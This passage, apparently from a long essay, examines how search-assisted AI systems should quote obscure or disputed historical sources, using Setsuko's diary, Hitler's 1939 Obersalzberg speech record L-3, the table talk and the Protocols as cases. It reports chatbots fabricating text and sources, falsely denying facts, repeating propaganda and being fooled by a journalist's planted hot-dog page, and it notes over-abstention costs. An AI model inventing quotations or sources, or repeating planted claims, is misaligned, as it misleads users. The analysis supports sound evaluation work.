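Thakur and colleagues count a false denial as a failure, which is the right rule for archives. Qwen3 32B told a user that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection, but it gives four points. A system that answers "Goebbels never wrote that" because it failed to find the sentence makes the same mistake. The instructions did not warn the models that the wiki might be out of date, and a warning might have prevented some of the denials.

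Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, also found that search reduced abstention. Their unanswerable questions concerned unknown facts, rested on false assumptions or left out necessary details. The average abstention rate for nine models fell from about 54% without search to 48% with it, but one small model, Hermes3-3B, caused most of the drop. The average for the other eight fell only from about 53% to 50%.

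More usefully for archives, models abstained much more often when a retrieved passage contained evidence that the question had no answer ("negative evidence"). Bytwerk's report that he could find no source for the big-lie quotation is an example. Librarians could help by publishing short notes on quotations they have failed to trace and listing where they looked.

A misleading passage is much more dangerous than one that merely lacks the answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) explicitly told three small models to abstain if the text lacked enough information. Given five related passages that did not contain the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Setiawan then replaced one of the five with a passage that gave a false answer in place of the correct one, such as "Anne Archer" for the singer Tami Lynn. The models answered 41.6%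 of the time, and 63% of those responses repeated the false answer.

One stricter check compared the answer with the model's answer from memory and abstained if the two conflicted. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded about half of the questions that the model had previously answered correctly from good passages. The check would be a poor choice for obscure documents, because the model's memory of them is probably wrong or empty.

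### An answer when the words are missing

A system should put a diarist's words in quotation marks only if a retrieved text contains them. This rule can be stricter than the one for other questions. Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining every time the retrieved passages are insufficient, because models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. The models often knew the answer already, and some questions needed only a yes or a no. But a model cannot guess a diarist's exact sentence, and even if it recalled the sentence correctly, a user could not verify it without a source.

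It can still help the user. Suppose that a system had searched the open web and a Japanese library catalogue for Setsuko's diary and had found only Sand's article. It could answer:

I found no full text of this diary, in English or Japanese, on the open web or in the library catalogue I searched, though it may still exist in places I can't search. The original is in a Japanese edition that the diarist's family printed privately in 2019. I have not found a library that holds it, but Jordan Sand, who teaches at Georgetown University, has used a copy. In an article of 27 August 2026, he quotes part of the entry for 20 August 1944. In his translation, she hopes to be "no weaker than the Japanese women who made the ultimate sacrifice" on Saipan. According to his article, she was not on the island and was responding to a newspaper report about Japanese civilians who killed themselves at the end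 of the battle.

The program should fill in the list of searches from its own log. If the model writes the list, it may be as unreliable as Gemini's claim to have used NPR. The answer should also mention any site that blocked access or failed to load, since the user might be able to open the site.

The paraphrase needs support from a named secondary source. If Sand had only mentioned that the diary existed, the system should leave the paraphrase out rather than build one from other people's diaries of the battle, even if they seem typical.

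The end of the answer depends on what is known about the original. For a text in the German Propaganda Archive, the system can add to the source line that Bytwerk owns originals of most of the material and may respond to reasonable requests from scholars for copies they can't get elsewhere.

### Is a system that often abstains still useful?

Someone who works on obscure material could object that a careful system will nearly always report finding nothing. They might then go back to a chatbot that produces a full page of text, as Gemini did for Sand.

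The objection holds for crude methods. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, found that some models also abstained when they could have answered, and that abstaining more often does not necessarily make a model more useful. In the *Minecraft* test, training a small model to abstain raised its rate of proper abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model, Trust-Align 3B, attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

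Suppose users ask for 100 obscure texts and the archive holds 20 of them. At the rates in that test, Trust-Align 3B would try to answer about 9 of the 20 requests for texts the archive holds and give about 9 unsupported answers or false denials on the other 80. Gemma 4 31B would try about 19 of the 20 and make about 13 such mistakes. The trained model makes about four fewer mistakes but doesn't try to answer about ten more requests for texts the archive holds, which is worse overall if a string match can block most of the false quotations anyway. The rates for historical documents could be quite different, so an archive should measure its own with texts it holds and texts it knows it lacks.

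When Setiawan added the instruction to abstain, the models answered 79.3% of the questions for which they had good passages, down from 91.7%. But more than half of the answers they no longer gave had been wrong.

The objection is even weaker for quotations, because the system withholds only the invented words. A historian who learns that a family printed the diary in 2019 can look for the book or write to someone who has used it. Relying on Gemini's page of text, the same historian would have looked for an invented typist on Saipan.

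Abstention does not solve Sand's wider problem that popular sources crowd out the rest. A student who asks how Japanese civilians saw the battle, without naming a diarist, may get accurate quotations from well-known diaries and never learn that schoolgirls kept diaries for homework. The system would have no reason to abstain, because it found something to quote. It could at least name the collections it quoted from and mention any unpublished or privately printed diaries listed in a catalogue.

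## When the record is disputed: Hitler's speech of 22 August 1939 and his table talk

Setsuko's diary is genuine, but a search can't find it. Anyone can retrieve two of the most quoted sources for Hitler and copy them exactly, but historians disagree about how far they record his words. One is a record of the speech he gave to his commanders on 22 August 1939, and the other is the collection of notes known as his table talk.

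### The sentence about the Armenians

Hitler gave the speech at his house on the Obersalzberg, a mountain in Bavaria, ten days before Germany attacked Poland. In one record of it, he asks, "Who after all is today speaking about the destruction of the Armenians?" The Ottoman Empire had murdered at least 600,000 Armenians during the First World War, and the question implies that the world had already forgotten them.

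No full transcript of the speech seems to survive, so historians work from summaries. The Nuremberg prosecutors had three, and officers who attended left others.

| Record | Origin | Does it have the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| L-3 | A text that the American journalist Louis Lochner got from a German informant | Yes |
| 798-PS | An unsigned copy from the files of the German high command | No |
| 1014-PS | Unsigned notes of a "second speech", from the same files | No |
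| Boehm's account | Admiral Hermann Boehm, who was present | No |
| Halder's diary | General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, who was present | No |

L-3 is by far the most lurid, though much of it has a counterpart elsewhere. In 798-PS, Hitler worries that some *Schweinehund* ("swine") will offer to mediate at the last minute. In L-3 he has the same worry, but he uses *Saukerl* ("pig of a fellow"), names the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, and threatens to trample on his belly in front of the photographers. In 1014-PS, the aim of the war is the "removal of living forces", not the arrival at a certain line. L-3 also contrasts reaching lines with "physically demolishing the opponent". But the question about the Armenians and a remark about Genghis Khan a few sentences earlier have no counterpart.

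In L-3 the question follows an order to kill Polish women and children. Writers often quote it as a remark about the Jews, but the English text of L-3 never mentions them. A system that quotes the question should therefore include the sentence about the Poles.

The English wording also varies. The version above comes from the translation that the British embassy in Berlin sent to London three days after the speech. The better-known version is "Who, after all, speaks today of the annihilation of the Armenians?" Turning the embassy's twelve-word version into this one takes four word edits, a drift of 0.33. The German text is *Wer redet heute noch von der Vernichtung der Armenier?* It has no phrase for "after all", and neither English version translates *noch* ("still").

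Other differences distort the meaning more. In the embassy's L-3, Hitler tells his commanders to think as "gentlemen" and to see the peoples of the Far East and Arabia as "lacquered half maniacs". The German has *Herren*, which here means "masters", and *Halbaffen*, "half-apes". The embassy's text also has "many women and children" being sent to their deaths, where the German has *Mann, Weib und Kind*, "man, woman and child". The translator or a typist seems to have turned *Mann* into "many". Quoting the English exactly would make the order seem less sweeping than it is in the German record.

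### How L-3 reached the press and the prosecution

*World Domination and Genocide*, a University of Wisconsin lecture (Domeier, 2023), traces L-3 to Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence. Canaris heard the speech, took notes, and gave a handwritten text to Ludwig Beck, a former chief of the general staff who opposed Hitler. Beck had Hermann Maass take it to Lochner, who ran the Associated Press's Berlin office.

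Lochner first took it to the American embassy, where the diplomat in charge, Alexander Kirk, refused to keep such "dynamite" in the building. Lochner then tried the British, who sent their translation to London on 25 August.

The British covering letter describes Lochner's informant as a staff officer who got the text from one of the generals present. Maass was a civilian and Canaris an admiral, so the letter doesn't fit this account well. Lochner may have disguised his source, which would have been sensible in Berlin in 1939, but in that case the letter can't confirm the route either.

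Even the messenger's identity is easy to get wrong. The published transcript of the lecture gives his dates as 1877 to 1970, although Domeier also explains that the Nazis killed him. Those dates belong to Hermann Maas, a Heidelberg pastor. A program that links names to biographies would probably rely on the dates and attach the document to the wrong man.

Lochner printed the speech at the start of a book during the war and gave his copy to the American prosecutors in 1945. Their staff listed what the prosecutors would need before using it, including the informant and an original or authenticated copy, but they obtained neither. The Nazis had killed Canaris, Beck and Maass. Lochner was in Nuremberg as a reporter but did not testify about the document.

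Meanwhile the prosecutors had found 798-PS and 1014-PS in captured files, and they offered those as exhibits instead of L-3. On 26 November 1945 one of them, Sidney Alderman, said they had concluded that L-3 was "a slightly garbled merger of the two speeches". By then the prosecution had already released L-3 to the press by including 250 copies in the papers for journalists. It apologised afterwards, but Domeier doubts that the release was an accident.

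Archives' descriptions of L-3 can mislead a model. According to a note from the German edition of the documents, reproduced in Wikimedia Commons' *A Hitler 08 22 1939 at Obersalzberg* (2005), the prosecution did not submit L-3 as an exhibit. *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech*, a Consider the Source New York page for teachers, has a label stating that L-3 went to the tribunal but "was deemed unreliable". A model could easily misreport that as a ruling by the judges, even though L-3 was never an exhibit before them. The label also describes the sentence as Hitler's reference to the genocide "as a model for his own future policies", which treats the unreliable text as fact and reads more into it than it contains. The label also wrongly places the Obersalzberg in Poland.

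### What historians argue

Domeier considers L-3 the most authentic record of the speech. He argues that German historians of the 1960s and 1970s, above all Winfried Baumgart, dismissed it partly to protect the reputation of the generals, who in L-3 hear plans for mass murder and do not object. He says Baumgart believed that opponents of Hitler had dramatised the text to push Britain into acting, and that Andreas Hillgruber went further and called it a forgery. A system that retrieves only the lecture should attribute this account of the historians' views and motives to Domeier, because he disagrees with them.

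He replies to Baumgart that Lochner's informants meant the text for the Americans, so they had no reason to exaggerate it for the British. This isn't convincing, because people who hoped to alarm Washington had much the same motive for making the speech sound worse.

The argument from tone is better. Baumgart doubted that Hitler would have used a word like *Saukerl* in front of his generals, but *Schweinehund*, which appears in the record Baumgart preferred, is hardly more polite. General Curt Liebmann, who was there, wrote in November 1939 that the "brash and boastful tone was repulsive". His notes make L-3's general manner believable, but they don't confirm any particular sentence.

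Domeier also points to L-3's word for ruling the world, *Erd-Herrschaft*, which is very rare in German. He found it in Nietzsche with the same hyphen and takes this as a sign that Hitler had read him. But a hyphen is inaudible, so the spelling must come from whoever wrote the text down. That person could have supplied the word too, and a well-read officer seems at least as likely as Hitler to have used a term from Nietzsche.

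One detail in L-3 is strong evidence of its origin, whether or not its wording is accurate. In the text, Hitler announces that the attack will begin early on Saturday. He had set it for Saturday 26 August and called it off only on the evening of the 25th. Since the British embassy sent the text to London on the 25th, the information must have come from someone close to the planning.

The sentence's absence from the other records is weaker evidence against it than it seems. L-3 has about 900 words in English. A two-hour speech at 120 words a minute runs to 14,400 words, so a summary of L-3's length would hold about 6% of it, and Domeier believes that Hitler spoke for several hours. Two listeners who each recorded so little could easily have recorded different remarks. L-3's length also counts against treating it as a transcript, and Domeier describes it as a shortened version of a text that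 was already a summary.

The records may not be independent either. In a later article, Domeier suggests that 798-PS could be a toned-down version of Canaris's notes. If he is right, the passages that 798-PS shares with L-3 come from a single listener, and somebody either cut the remark about the Armenians from 798-PS or added it to L-3.

The officers had their own reasons to prefer a milder text. In May 1946 Walter Siemers, who defended Admiral Raeder, disputed even the wording of 1014-PS. In the transcript passages that Domeier quotes, Siemers admitted that Hitler had used "sharp" expressions but denied the phrase about living forces, and he told the court how much the question mattered for the commanders' reputation. Boehm's account served the same defence, so its omission of the Armenians also calls for some caution.

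Other historians remain divided. Kevork Bardakjian defended L-3 in the Zoryan Institute's *Hitler and the Armenian Genocide* (1985), which opens by attributing the question to Hitler without qualification. The Holocaust historian Christopher Browning thinks L-3 is probably apocryphal. Stefan Ihrig, author of a book on Germany and the Armenian genocide, calls the document's origin "sketchy" but allows that the other listeners may just not have written the remark down. L-3 probably goes back to someone who heard the speech, and Hitler may well have said something like the sentence about the Armenians, but nobody can show that he used those words.

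News reports tend to miss this distinction. *Notes from Poland* reported in 2022 that Domeier considers the records of the speech genuine, and quoted the text as a transcription made by "General" Canaris. "Genuine" could mean that the document dates from August 1939, that it comes from a listener, or that Hitler spoke the words in it. There is good evidence for the date, reasonable evidence that the document comes from a listener, and only indirect evidence that Hitler spoke the words.

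L-3 also exists in more than one version. According to Domeier, the copy in Lochner's papers has typing errors and lacks the last paragraph, in which Göring celebrates. The text he handed out at his lecture ends at the same point. If a user asks whether L-3 describes Göring dancing on a table, a string match against the lecture page will find nothing, although the full document includes the scene.

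### Hitler's table talk

Domeier defends L-3, a disputed source, by citing notes of Hitler's private conversations, which are also disputed. The same footnote refers readers to a critique of those notes by the Swedish historian Mikael Nilsson.

Between 1941 and 1944, Hitler talked at length over meals and late at night at his headquarters. Martin Bormann, later his secretary, arranged for officials to write down what Hitler said. Heinrich Heim, a lawyer on Bormann's staff, took notes from July 1941 to March 1942 and again in August and September 1942. Henry Picker replaced him from March to August 1942, and Bormann and Hans Müller added some later notes. The notes were published as several different books.

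| Edition | Editor or publisher | What the text is |
|---|---|---|
| German, 1951 | Henry Picker | His own notes and part of Heim's |
| French, from 1952 | François Genoud, a Swiss banker | A translation of a manuscript from Bormann's side |
| English, 1953 | Introduction by Hugh Trevor-Roper | A translation that relies heavily on Genoud's French |
| German, 1980 | Werner Jochmann | Heim's notes, from the manuscript that Genoud owned |

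English-speaking readers usually quote the English edition, and a web search will usually find it. Much of it is translated from Genoud's French translation of German notes on conversations. Genoud admired Hitler and later denied the Holocaust, which doesn't prove that he changed anything but is a good reason to compare his text with the German.

In the English edition's entry for 27 February 1942, Hitler says, "I shall never come personally to terms with the Christian lie." Jochmann's German text has *Man darf sich persönlich einer solchen Lüge niemals fügen*, which means roughly "One must never personally submit to such a lie". The German sentence has neither "I" nor "Christian". People quote the phrase "the Christian lie", but "Christian" is a guess at Hitler's meaning, though perhaps a fair one, since he was attacking the churches at the time.

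The American historian Richard Carrier pointed out differences of this kind in 2003. Nilsson later examined the history of the notes in much more detail, and he also criticises the German editions. He argues that Heim and Picker mostly wrote up the conversations afterwards, from memory and a few keywords, and that they and Bormann then revised the results. Many descriptions of the table talk instead present it as a shorthand record. Nilsson also argues that Trevor-Roper knew about problems with the English text and did not tell his readers.

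Nilsson accepts that the notes go back to things Hitler said, but objects to historians who quote them as his exact words. Those who defend the notes usually rely on people who were there, such as Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who vouched for Picker's edition in his memoirs. Speer could judge whether the talk sounded like Hitler, but he could hardly have checked the wording years later. The historian Clemens Vollnhals considers Jochmann's edition the most reliable. This is compatible with Nilsson's view, because an edition can be the most reliable available and still not give Hitler's exact words.

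A system should therefore quote Jochmann's German, add a translation labelled as its own, and introduce the quotation with "Heim's notes have Hitler saying" instead of "Hitler said". If it has only the English edition, it can quote that and note that the text was translated partly from French.

Genoud also published monologues that Bormann supposedly took down in early 1945. They appeared first in French and English, and the later German edition is itself a translation, so a system that prioritises the original language would pick the wrong text.

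### A proven forgery

Unlike these disputed records, *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is a fabrication, presented as the minutes of a secret meeting of Jewish leaders who plan to rule the world. A Russian newspaper first printed it in 1903. In 1921 *The Times* of London showed that its author had copied much of it from Maurice Joly's 1864 French satire of Napoleon III, which had nothing to do with a Jewish plot. For example, Joly compares a controlled press to the many-armed god Vishnu, and the *Protocols* uses the same comparison for newspapers under supposed Jewish control.

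People still circulate the *Protocols* as genuine, but no serious historian thinks the meeting it describes took place. The text is fixed within any one edition, so retrieval can reproduce it exactly. The correct attribution is to the forgery, as in "The forged *Protocols* has its imaginary speakers claim that…". "According to the *Protocols*, Jewish leaders planned" would be wrong even if the quotation after it were exact, because it implies that the leaders and the plan existed.

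In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler cited the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* and treated a newspaper's insistence that it was a forgery as the best proof that it was genuine. An answer that quotes this passage has to say both that the words are Hitler's and that the *Protocols* is a forgery.

Experts can also quickly change their minds about a document. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* bought sixty volumes of supposed Hitler diaries, and Trevor-Roper pronounced them genuine. He had changed his mind by the time of the press conference, and forensic tests soon confirmed that Konrad Kujau had forged them. If an index held only the first newspaper report, the program would find a respected historian's endorsement of a fake. Before citing an expert's statement, the program should look for later ones by the same person, and it should print the date of the one it uses.

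### What assistants do with conflicting pages

For the question about the Armenians, a search could return the teaching page that describes L-3 as unreliable, the news report that describes it as genuine, and Bardakjian's study, which treats the sentence as fact. No published test seems to have used these documents. The closest evidence comes from research on false news stories, where assistants also have to choose between conflicting pages.

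For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. On average, the chatbots rejected the false story about three quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were less likely than ordinary search results to leave a false story unchallenged, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages were more likely to.

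NewsGuard's test a year earlier looked worse. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases in August 2025, ranging from 10% for Claude to about 57% for Inflection's model. Comparing the two results doesn't show whether chatbots improved, because the questions and tools were different and a chatbot can fail to reject a story without repeating it.

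One question in the earlier test concerned a fabricated quotation. A Russian influence operation had claimed that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six of the ten chatbots repeated this as fact, including Claude, which had the lowest error rate overall. The story came from the Pravda network, about 150 sites run from Moscow.

The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites directly in March 2025 but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. A quotation system with a list of banned websites would have the same weakness, since a forged sentence can reach it through any unlisted site that copied it.

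Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. This count is not an error rate, and Full Fact deliberately chose claims that were already misleading people. More usefully, it found that the chatbots gave false answers both before and after it published its own article on a claim. An assistant could likewise give false answers despite Bytwerk's page on forgeries.

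A follow-up, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the charity put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The answers were usually right, and the chatbots resisted long-established misinformation, but some answered the same question correctly one day and wrongly another. On 15 September, for example, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

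One good answer about L-3 is therefore weak evidence that a system handles it properly. Suppose that a system leaves out the dispute in one answer out of ten, at random. The chance that a designer who asks ten times sees no failure at all is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Asking thirty times would reduce the chance to about 4%.

Sometimes an assistant finds no conflict because only one page covers the subject. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, exploited this by inventing a subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how he put a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", ranked himself first and cited a made-up championship in South Dakota. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the page took him 20 minutes to write, and within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries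 were repeating the claim, though Claude was not.

Futurism points out that it worked because the chatbots' training data had nothing on the subject, so they relied on what they found online. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he had started from a tip about how to manipulate these tools. It was one experiment on a subject nobody cared about, and planting a claim about a famous event would be harder.

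An obscure quotation is easier to fake than one from a famous event, because there may be no other pages to check it against. Somebody could invent a sentence for a minor Nazi official, add a plausible newspaper and date, and post it online. The system should therefore treat a quotation as unverified if it appears on only one page, with no scan or catalogue entry for the original.

All these tests are of limited use for historical disputes. Their questions have settled answers, so a chatbot does well by rejecting the false claim. With L-3, both "Hitler said it" and "this is a fake quotation" are wrong, and a model that has learned to debunk claims might well choose the second. A better test would give the model one page with evidence for L-3 and one with evidence against it, then add nine copies of either page and ask again. The copies add no evidence, so the answer should not change, and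 if it does, the model is responding to the number of pages.

### An answer that reports the dispute

Suppose a user asks, "Did Hitler say 'Who, after all, speaks today of the annihilation of the Armenians?'" A system that holds the records could answer:

Hitler may have asked his commanders on 22 August 1939 who still spoke of the destruction of the Armenians, but historians disagree. The question appears in only one record of the speech, Nuremberg document L-3, where it follows an order to kill Polish civilians. In the translation that the British embassy in Berlin sent to London three days after the speech, it reads, "Who after all is today speaking about the destruction of the Armenians?" Other translations word it differently. The journalist Louis Lochner received the text of L-3 from a German informant, and it may go back to notes by Admiral Canaris. Two other records from Nuremberg,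 798-PS and 1014-PS, omit the question, as does Admiral Boehm's account. All of these are summaries, so the omission does not prove that Hitler didn't say it. Norman Domeier and Kevork Bardakjian defend L-3, while Winfried Baumgart and Christopher Browning doubt it. They disagree about Hitler's words, not about the Armenian genocide, which is an established fact.

The length is reasonable for this question, but products often shorten answers, and a user may copy only the line with the quotation. The doubt should therefore be in the same sentence as the quotation, as in "According to L-3, a disputed record, Hitler asked…" If the explanation came two sentences later, anyone who copied only "Hitler asked…" would present a contested quotation as certain.

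The opposite error is to treat a settled fact as open because some people deny it. If a user follows up with "So is the Armenian genocide disputed too?", the answer should begin with "No". The genocide is established by a large body of documents and testimony independent of L-3, and would be even if Lochner had invented the whole speech. The system can add that successive Turkish governments have denied the genocide. Answering "Historians and the Turkish government disagree" would present a political position as one side of a scholarly debate.

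The evidence that Hitler planned the attack does not depend on L-3, though Domeier mentions that some writers have misused the document to argue that Germany was not to blame for the war.

According to the introduction to *Die Ansprache Hitlers vor den Oberbefehlshabern*, an online edition of the speech from German History in Documents and Images, Hitler had already told his generals on 23 May 1939 that an invasion of Poland was unavoidable. Documents 798-PS and 1014-PS, which the prosecution did use, also record him preparing his commanders for war.

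A useful test for separating a scholarly dispute from denial is whether each side can explain the evidence. Software can't separate them by counting pages, because deniers publish books and websites too. Baumgart and Domeier disagree about who wrote L-3 and why, but they accept the same set of documents, and a signed copy of Canaris's notes could settle much of the argument. People who deny the genocide have to dismiss the documents, the witnesses and most historians.

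A model shouldn't have to make this judgement again for every question. An archive could have a historian write a short status note for each contested document, and the program would attach the note to every passage from that document. For L-3 the note might be "Origin probable, wording disputed", with the names of the main historians on each side. For the English table talk it might be "Based on notes, translated partly through French", and for the *Protocols* "Forgery". Each note needs its author's name and a date, because a note on the table talk from before Nilsson's work would now be out of date.
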